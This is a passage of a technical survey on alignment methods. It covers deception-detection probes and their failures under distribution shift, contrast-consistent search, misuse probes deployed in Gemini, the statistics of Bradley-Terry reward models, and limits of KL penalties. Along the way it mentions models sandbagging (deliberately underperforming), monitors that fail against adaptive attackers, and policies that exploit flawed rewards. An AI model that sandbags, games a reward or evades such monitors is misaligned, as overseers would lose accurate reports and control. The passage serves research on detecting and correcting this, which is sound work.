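If the right direction exists but training misses it, restricting the probe might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. They projected the activations onto their top 100 principal components, then searched for a small subset of components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer to the other datasets. With 8 to 15 components, the probe performed almost as well as one trained on the target data.

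That search used labels from the target, which a developer would not have. Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model read the examples at the two ends of each direction, describe the contrast, and judge whether it would hold elsewhere. Keeping the 19 top-rated directions raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, 78% of the way to the result with target labels. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, 25% of the way. Keeping the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help. These results are encouraging, but they come from one model and one source of training data.

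The other obvious remedy is to train the probe on many kinds of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. Training on all the domains together restored good performance. This shows that a shared direction exists, but not that the probe would work on a kind of lie missing from the training mixture. Moustafa and colleagues came closer to testing that. A measure of similarity between two probes' directions predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but computing it requires a probe trained on the target domain.

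Tests of transfer can also be too easy. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUC of 1.000 on the other two. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the surface form of the responses.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Inputs can drift from the training data within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B general yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They appended "Yes" and "No" to each question in turn and recorded the activations as the model processed the answer. A logistic probe learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

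A user then declared it opposite day, and the transcript showed the model giving two false answers. The probe then rated false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. The probe may have learned to detect whatever answer was expected in context, as in the game with allies and rivals. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added correctly labelled opposite-day examples to the training data.

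In longer conversations, the improved probe continued to work on general facts but still reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, where it gave wrong answers higher factuality scores than right ones. In one of these conversations, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

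Several controls narrow down the cause. Most of the conversations were scripts that Gemma had not produced, but a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect. When a script had two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious, the direction flipped whenever the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The results were similar across all layers where the probe worked reliably. The effect was weaker in the 12B model and almost absent in the 4B one. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too poorly for a useful test.

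Lampinen and colleagues think that the representation follows the role the model is playing, and the conversation in which two copies of the model argue supports this. The probe fails on the topics where the model has started to say false things, which is a practical problem for a monitor whether or not the model's "beliefs" have changed. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of conversations. The chakra questions are a cleaner test than the questions about a model's consciousness, whose correct answers are open to dispute.

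### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes need labels, and people cannot label statements whose truth they don't know. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaces the target "what the model knows" with a differentiable surrogate that needs no labels. It turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

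(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency, and is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.25 in that case and no penalty when one of the probabilities is zero.

The loss is not convex. A probe that gets every answer confidently right has a loss near zero, and so does the same probe with the sign of every weight flipped, which gets every answer wrong. Averaging the two gives a probe with all weights at zero and a loss of 0.25. The loss can't be used to tell which of the two probes is truthful. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that an unsupervised method therefore has to choose the sign in some other way. Burns and colleagues reported whichever sign gave the higher accuracy.

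Early results for CCS were promising. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A prompt full of wrong answers lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on that model.

The theoretical argument was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can be, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero.

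Farquhar and colleagues note that this proves only that such a probe exists among all possible functions. A linear probe might be unable to express it, or training might not find it. They therefore looked for cases in which training does find one. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and ran CCS on the language model Chinchilla-70B. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many training runs produced probes that instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS mostly recovered that opinion.

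CCS also agreed with plain principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, more often than two independent methods would. CCS's loss therefore seems to contribute little, and both methods seem to pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that truth-like features are few enough to list and pick out the model's own knowledge, because a model trained on internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many different people. Lampinen and colleagues found that after a long conversation, CCS often did worse than chance even on general facts.

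### Features that are not single directions

In these cases a good linear probe existed, or might have. For some features no single direction is adequate. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several besides the circle of weekdays:

- The months of the year also lie on a circle, in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.
- Numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in three language models, and so do the chemical elements in Llama 3 70B.
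- Recurrent networks have stored a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion.
- In GPT-2 Large, the word "an" corresponds to closeness to a central point.

A probe for a curved feature can fit its training data well and still fail on new inputs. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, and a linear probe is fitted by least squares to predict the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. If it is trained only on Monday to Thursday, it predicts 1.1, 1.9, 3.1 and 3.9 for those days, which is nearly perfect. For Friday, Saturday and Sunday it predicts 3.7, 2.5 and 1.3, because the circle curves back toward Monday. A probe that computes the angle from two directions would get all seven right.

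Curvature may also limit attempts to control a model by adding a direction to its activations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets that this method worked more reliably when the direction clearly separated examples of the target behaviour from examples without it. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that the model does not represent linearly, but a badly estimated direction would produce the same correlation.

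### Probes in production

Developers nevertheless use probes in products, mainly to detect misuse by people. Google DeepMind has deployed them in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. This is partly because averaging over tokens dilutes short harmful passages. If 50 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt are harmful, they get 0.5% of the weight. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead fixed much of the problem without any long training prompts, but probes also needed varied training data to transfer broadly.

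Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as a Gemini model prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to Gemini gave a lower error than using either alone, though with wide error bars. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

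*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used a small recurrent network instead of a linear probe, and trained it on over a million labelled pieces of conversations in which AI agents carry out tasks. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the recorded attackers could not respond to the probe, and the firm that supplied the attacks had also supplied some of the training data.

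This approach suits misuse because the harm is usually visible in the text. Alfano and colleagues could generate attacks automatically and have a language model label them, which brings the training data closer to the inputs the monitor will receive. For deception, the correct label depends on what the model believes, so two identical sentences can need different labels. Producing a million labeled examples of deception would first require a reliable way to find out what the model believes.

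## Do pairwise comparisons reveal a single reward?

Labels for a reward model are easier to collect than labels for a deception probe, because annotators only have to pick the response they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the model assumes that

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Each comparison contributes a factor σ(winner's score − loser's score) to the likelihood, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the logistic loss of that difference, summed over all comparisons. The sum is convex in the scores.

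If people do choose this way, minimizing the expected loss recovers the true win probability of every pair that annotators compare, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. The scores are unique up to an added constant, provided that a chain of compared pairs connects every two responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, adding 5 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the loss. Each prompt likewise has its own constant, since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. A finite sample also needs some upsets for the best scores to be finite. If annotators do compare across the pairs but neither C nor D ever beats A or B, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two groups' scores grows.

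### The cycle condition

The log-odds of a preference with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that A is preferred to B equal the difference in their scores, r_A − r_B, so log-odds sum to zero around any cycle: (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs, there are scores that fit all the win probabilities.

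Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, so the log-odds of A over C must be 1.69, meaning A beats C 84.5% of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 70% of the time, no set of scores fits. Their preferences are still transitive, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. If C instead beats A 60% of the time, the majority preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three majorities.

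Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition of intermediate strength. When A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. If the larger of those two rates is 70%, then A beating C 70% of the time just satisfies the condition, while 65% violates it even though the majorities are still transitive. The condition holds in every model that gives each item one score and makes the choice probability an increasing function (the link function) of the score difference. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the link function is σ.

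Scores can pass the cycle test and still measure something other than quality. Suppose annotators like bullet points, and a response that has them gains 0.5 in log-odds against any response that lacks them. This bonus depends only on whether the response has bullet points, so it cancels around every cycle. The Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly and adds 0.5 to the score of every response with bullet points.

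### What fitting returns when the condition fails

The loss has a minimum whether or not the cycle condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from a constant factor and an added constant, the expected loss is the average KL divergence between the true win probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities, and the closest model depends on which pairs are in the data.

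The table gives the best fit for four sets of preferences when annotators compare every pair equally often. Each cell lists how often A beats B, B beats C and A beats C.

| True win rates | Fitted win rates | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 84.5% | 70%, 70%, 84.5% | A, B, C |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 64%, 64%, 76% | A, B, C |
| 70%, 70%, 40% | 53%, 53%, 57% | A, B, C |
| 60%, 88%, 60% | 47%, 75%, 73% | B, A, C |

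In the third row, where the majorities form a cycle, the ranking depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare A with C more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted ranking becomes C, B, A, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The fourth row is more worrying because its majorities are transitive and A beats both B and C, yet the fit ranks B first. It follows an example by Xing, who explains such data by limited attention. B and C might be near-copies that differ in one obvious mistake, while A takes a different approach whose advantages are hard to check. Annotators then notice the small difference between B and C more easily than the large difference between A and C. The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. More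 comparisons of the same kind do not help, because many combinations of true value and attention produce the same win rates. Hidden differences matter most for alignment, since the fault in a subtly deceptive answer is hard to see.

Developers can also collect data in a way that makes the model true by construction. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution and the losing response comes independently from another. The score is then

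r(x, y) = log(probability of y among winners / probability of y among losers).

A developer could draw the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one. If the strong model produces a certain response 2% of the time and the weak model produces it 0.5% of the time, the response's score is log 4, or 1.39. This score measures which model the response probably came from, so an excellent response that both models produce equally often scores zero. Independence between the winner and loser is sufficient for Bradley-Terry to hold, but it isn't necessary. When annotators choose between two responses from the same model, the winner and loser are generally not independent, but Bradley-Terry may still hold.

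### One reward for many annotators

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many people. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses an example of this kind to show that pooling can create a cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons, the reward model's fitted scores are the same for all three responses, even though every annotator had strict preferences among them.

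Pooling annotators' comparisons can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if nobody disagrees about the order. Suppose every annotator follows the model exactly, but half are careful and half guess. The careful ones choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, so they choose A over C 98.8% of the time. The guessers choose each option 50% of the time, so the pooled rates are 70%, 70% and 74%. Given the first two rates, Bradley-Terry requires the third to be 84.5%.

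A single reward fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda score if comparisons are unlimited, both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool of candidates, and the reward model can give every response any score. A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating a response drawn at random from that pool. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to alignment, presents this result for the idealised case.

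At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each response's score is zero, so the response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. A response with a higher fitted score has a higher predicted average win rate, so the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda scores. This explains the fourth row of the table, where B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

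Borda scores favour responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over responses that some people love and others hate. That may suit a general-purpose assistant, but it can also favour blandness. The ranking also depends on the pool of sampled responses, which is harder to defend. In the fourth row, if C is half as common as A and B in the pool, A comes first. A language model that produces many paraphrases of C can therefore change which of A and B gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses from crowded regions, but its guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity between responses.

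The theorem's conditions also exclude some common practices. Many developers replace several annotators' votes on a pair with the majority choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Copeland would put A first in the fourth row, but it treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. Restricting the function class is worse, since a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

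### How much average satisfaction can be lost

A ranking by Borda score may not give people what they value most, because comparisons contain little information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. The probability that a user picks one response over another follows a Bradley-Terry model, with the difference between that user's utilities multiplied by β. At β = 5, a user whose utilities for two responses differ by 1 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations of users.

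Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose that 20% of users have utility 1 for A and 0 for everything else, while the other 80% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. At β = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with any other response, because the 20% nearly always choose A, while the 80% have a weak preference and choose the other response only 62% of the time. Every other pair is also tied. A gives users an average utility of 0.20 and each alternative gives 0.08, but the win rates don't show this difference. A method that has to guess among many tied responses will usually miss A and get an average utility about 2.5 times lower.

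Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 at β = 5. For a Bradley-Terry reward optimised without a KL penalty, the distortion is larger than this, but at most the square of it, or 6.4. For large β it is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount.

The result gets much worse when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Take β = 10 and suppose that one user in 5,000 has utility 1 for B and 0 for A and C, while everyone else has utility 1 for C, 0.1 for A and 0 for B. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but B's few supporters make it win slightly more often, 0.025% of the time against 0.022% for A. If C is more than about 21,000 times as common in the comparison data as A or B, this small difference outweighs the direct comparisons between A and B, of which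 A wins 73%, and the fitted reward ranks B above A. If the reference policy also almost never produces C, the trained policy is mostly limited to A and B, and training favors B, whose average utility is 1/500 of A's.

That example uses extreme numbers, and real datasets are unlikely to resemble it. It shows that no general guarantee exists, but not that ordinary training loses much. The construction also works only if the compared responses are very unlike the reference policy's own. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy, which would be closer to common practice. They do prove that the loss can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are chosen together instead of independently.

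### Why binary comparisons hide groups

When annotators split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. If each annotator makes a single comparison, these two cases produce the same data. A developer who wants to avoid responses that one group hates cannot identify them from this data, no matter how many annotators take part.

Linking several judgements to the same annotator removes some of this ambiguity. If each annotator judged two similar pairs, indifferent annotators would answer consistently about half the time, while members of opposed groups would nearly always do so. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of annotator types under mild structural conditions, and that asking for the best of three responses also works under suitable conditions. *From RLHF to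 Direct Alignment* (2026) states the requirement as rankings of at least three responses. Response times can also help because they carry information about preference strength.

Statisticians can still estimate groups from unlinked comparisons if they assume enough about those groups. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to human votes from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The largest component, with 59% of the comparisons, favored sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status, and the remaining 15% followed a third pattern. These percentages depend on assuming that a few groups exist and that each follows its own Bradley-Terry model with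 some random guessing, which the votes alone do not establish.

### Tests on human votes

Xing ran the most direct test on human judges, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes remained, covering 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, it averaged 2.5% and rarely reached the observed share (p = 0.008).

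A likelihood-ratio test comparing the best Bradley-Terry fit with a model that gives every pair its own win rate produced a similar result. The statistic was 70.6, but it would average about 43 if the data followed a Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.007).

So the model is false for these votes, but not by much. After a correction for sampling noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, while an evenly split vote contains one bit. The cyclic share, measured the same way, is 11% in the example with three win rates of 70% and 92% in the example in which C beats A 60% of the time. A nonzero cyclic share does not show that any majorities form a cycle.

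This test compares whole language models, using votes pooled across many prompts and voters. Pooling alone could produce the cyclic part, but so could varying attention, as Xing's theory proposes. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer probably takes the most effort. This suggests that attention plays a role but doesn't establish it. Pooling could also hide larger violations among responses to a single prompt, and those responses are what a reward model has to score.

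### Tests on model judges

Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons, so the consistency of the models' choices matters too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested whether three models chose transitively between long answers to the same question, by looking for cycles among sets of three answers. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The paper did not test the 1.3 million human judgements in its dataset for transitivity.

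It is hard to tell from a cycle rate alone whether Bradley-Terry is wrong, because the model itself predicts cycles. For example, the model holds exactly if the true win rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 84.5% for A over C. With one vote on each pair, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A then has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or 7.6%. The reverse cycle has the same probability, so 15.2% of such triples would be cyclic.

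*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) measured how often eight language models made cyclic choices between films. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of the triples were cyclic, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in simulations from the fitted Bradley-Terry models and 25% for coin flips. The judges were more consistent than the Bradley-Terry model predicted, which is reassuring about their rankings but does not confirm that model. With random sampling switched off, the judges gave nearly the same answer every time they saw a pair, so the fitted probabilities do not describe how often a judge's answer to the same pair changes.

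Chawla and colleagues ran a much stronger test, which covers every choice model with one score per item, an increasing link function and independent noise. They gave seven open-weight language models 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, choosing whom to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma, comparing city populations, and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. Each language model judged every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. The researchers then measured how far triples of items violated strong stochastic transitivity on average, and compared the result with simulations from a single ordering.

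The single ordering was rejected in nearly every case, and the violations remained when the prompt and the order of presentation were held fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The violations varied widely in size. Their average excess over the simulations was only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triple, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. The simulations are approximate because they use differences in Borda score in place of the unknown differences in true score. This approximation could matter for the smallest excesses but is unlikely to account for the largest.

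Chawla and colleagues propose that the violations occur because each model has several orderings and follows different ones on different occasions. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models often predicted held-out pairs better than a single one did, especially for half-lives and moral dilemmas. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the mixture fitted to Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine had only one ordering, even though the test had found an average excess of 0.033. Mixtures also appeared in factual tasks, where they seem to reflect confusion more than competing values. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, some components ranked Denver third among the 50 cities and another ranked it 41st.

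These tests can reject transitivity, but a failure to reject it is weak evidence that it holds. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts from the assumption that some majorities form a cycle or are on the verge of doing so, and rejects it only if the evidence for a consistent ranking is strong enough. The rate of falsely concluding that a consistent ranking exists stays near the chosen level however many items there are. The method needs the same number of independent comparisons for every pair, which preference datasets rarely have, and so far Toyoda has applied it only to simulated data.

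### Is the right order enough?

One could reply that this matters little as long as better responses get higher scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls this property order consistency and proposes training ordinary classifiers as another way to achieve it.

The Borda theorem supports this reply. Suppose a single true score determines the choice probabilities, but through an increasing link function other than σ. A response with a higher true score is then more likely to win against any given opponent, so it has a higher Borda score, and the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards rank the responses correctly. The ranking is therefore correct even when the link function is wrong, if the theorem's other conditions hold. A system that generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest reward uses only this ranking.

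The argument fails when the choices don't come from a single score. In the table's fourth row, A wins both of its pairwise comparisons but still ranks second. When the majority preferences form a cycle, there is no correct ranking to recover.

Reinforcement learning also uses the differences between scores. Under the standard KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of one response over another by e raised to the reward difference divided by the penalty weight. In the example with three win rates of 70%, the fitted scores of A and C differ by 1.15, while the log-odds from their direct comparison are 0.85. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the fitted difference multiplies the odds of A over C by about 100,000, while the direct one multiplies them by about 4,800, so a modest error in the score difference becomes a 21-fold error in the odds. Halpern and colleagues make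 the general point that strong optimisation can magnify small errors of aggregation.

The error is harmless in this example because A is the best response. The sizes of the differences matter when training has to trade one outcome against another. Suppose a change to the policy replaces B with A on half the prompts and with C on the other half. This is an improvement only if B is closer in value to C than to A, which the order A, B, C does not tell us. Training a language model constantly involves such trade-offs, because the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt.

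So the reply works for choosing among finished responses when people share one ordering, but it is much weaker for training a policy to maximize average reward.

### Alternatives to Bradley-Terry

Some developers keep the Bradley-Terry model and clean the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the model as a smooth surrogate for preferences that are partly intransitive. Its pipeline detects cycles and near ties, then corrects or down-weights labels that conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified data. Agreement with human judgement was 93% on objective attributes and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but if a cycle comes from real disagreement, it removes one side's preferences.

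Another option is to estimate the link function from the data. Chawla and colleagues do this in their simulations with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting increasing curve without assuming a formula. This approach would accommodate win rates such as 70%, 70% and 70%, but it can't represent a cycle, because any increasing function of a score difference implies a ranking. Estimating the link function also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. Doubling every score and stretching the link function to match gives the same win probabilities, so a developer would have to set the KL penalty without knowing what a score difference of 1 means.

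To represent cycles, a model has to take both responses as input together and predict which one wins. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), even reward models with several dimensions usually combine them into one number, and so still imply a ranking. Early pairwise models avoid this but require much more computation. Ranking 64 responses takes 64 evaluations with a reward model and 2,016 with a pairwise model that compares every pair once.

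A pairwise model also changes what training should aim for, since there may be no best response. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. With win rates of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for C over A, the solution is to give A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Any fixed response wins exactly half of its comparisons with this mixture. If one response beats every other, the solution is to always give that response. Nash learning therefore correctly chooses A in the table's fourth row, which Bradley-Terry gets wrong.

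Nash learning also has a better theoretical guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, whichever pairs annotators compare and however closely the policy must stay to the reference policy. The proof assumes that the method solves the game exactly. In practice, developers approximate the solution by training the policy against earlier versions of itself, which is a harder optimisation problem than maximising a fixed reward.

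Nash learning is still limited by the information in the comparisons. It cannot find the response that 20% of users love if the win rates are all 50%, and it reproduces the mistakes annotators make when they miss differences between responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding an exact copy of a response leaves the solution unchanged, but adding a near-copy can change it, however little the copy differs from the original.

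## What does a KL penalty guarantee when the reward is wrong?

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy among responses that the reward model scores reliably. Those should be responses like the reference policy's own, because the comparisons usually involve such responses. For each prompt, training tries to find the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty.

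### The best policy under the penalty

This problem has an exact solution. Multiply the reference probability of each response y by e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward, and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

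Suppose the reference policy gives responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 in 90%, 9% and 1% of cases. At β = 0.5, the best policy changes these shares to 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9%. At β = 0.1, it gives the response with reward 2 in 99.96% of cases. If the reward of 2 is a mistake, the penalty does almost nothing to stop the policy from exploiting it. As a rule of thumb, a group of responses with total reference probability q gets most of the probability once its reward advantage exceeds β · log(1/q), which is 0.46 for a 1% group at β = 0.1.

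### What a small KL bounds

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any event to √(KL/2). With a KL of 0.04 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the probability of any event can change by at most about 14 percentage points. If the true reward always lies between 0 and 1, its average can fall by at most about 0.14.

Rare events can still become much more common. At a KL of 0.04 nats, something the reference policy does once in a million responses can rise to about once in 190. A small KL therefore limits how often the policy departs from the reference, but not the harm each departure does.

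Staying close to the reference policy also has to be safe. The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time because it can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

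Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about an idealised Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable pattern of behaviour and less weight to patterns that need longer programs. Suppose 100 extra bits of program are enough to describe "after this unprecedented event, start maximising reward". A policy that follows this pattern then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 69 nats, however long it runs, and more training data barely changes this bound. Real language models only roughly resemble such an imitator. But when Cohen and colleagues trained a policy with Mixtral-8x7B as the reference model, the policy did exploit the probability that the reference model still gave to simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

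### Heavy tails

The exact solution exists only if Z, the reference policy's average of e^(r/β), is finite. Z is infinite for every β if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The penalised objective then has no maximum.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target, however high, and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy has a mean proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by moving a little probability to responses that score above a high threshold t.

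Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, which gives an average reward of 2. Only one response in a million scores above 1,000. Raising that share to 5/t, or 0.5%, costs

0.005 · log(0.005/0.000001) + 0.995 · log(0.995/0.999999) ≈ 0.038 nats.

This change raises the average score by about 10, because 0.5% of responses now score at least 1,000, and those responses average 2,000. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a KL divergence of only 0.00007 nats.

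If the reward is normally distributed instead, the same KL (0.0376 before rounding) can raise its average by at most √(2 · 0.0376), or about 0.27 standard deviations. Shifting the whole distribution up slightly achieves this maximum. Getting the same gain from responses more than five standard deviations above average would require a KL of about 0.6 nats, because such responses are rare.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. The theorem still holds because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that can choose its next-token probabilities freely can produce any distribution over texts.

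The proxy reward can be written as the true reward plus an error. If the true reward is light-tailed, a vanishing KL keeps its average near the reference policy's, even as the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. The catastrophe in their theorem is only that training fails to improve the true reward. If the true reward has a heavy lower tail, meaning that rare responses do enormous harm, it can collapse, because the same construction can move probability to those responses.

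### Light-tailed, independent errors

If the error is independent of the true reward and both have thin enough tails, the outlook is much better. Let v be the true reward and x the error. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by

e^((v + x)/β) = e^(v/β) · e^(x/β).

Because v and x are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward. A policy trained on the flawed reward therefore gets the same true reward as a policy trained on the correct one at the same β. The error only moves the policy further from the reference policy. For example, if the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error is normal with standard deviation 3, then at β = 1 the true reward rises by 1 with or without the error, but the error raises the KL from 0.5 to 5 nats.

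Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the true reward has no upper bound, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result requires Z to stay finite at every β, so both tails must fall faster than any exponential.

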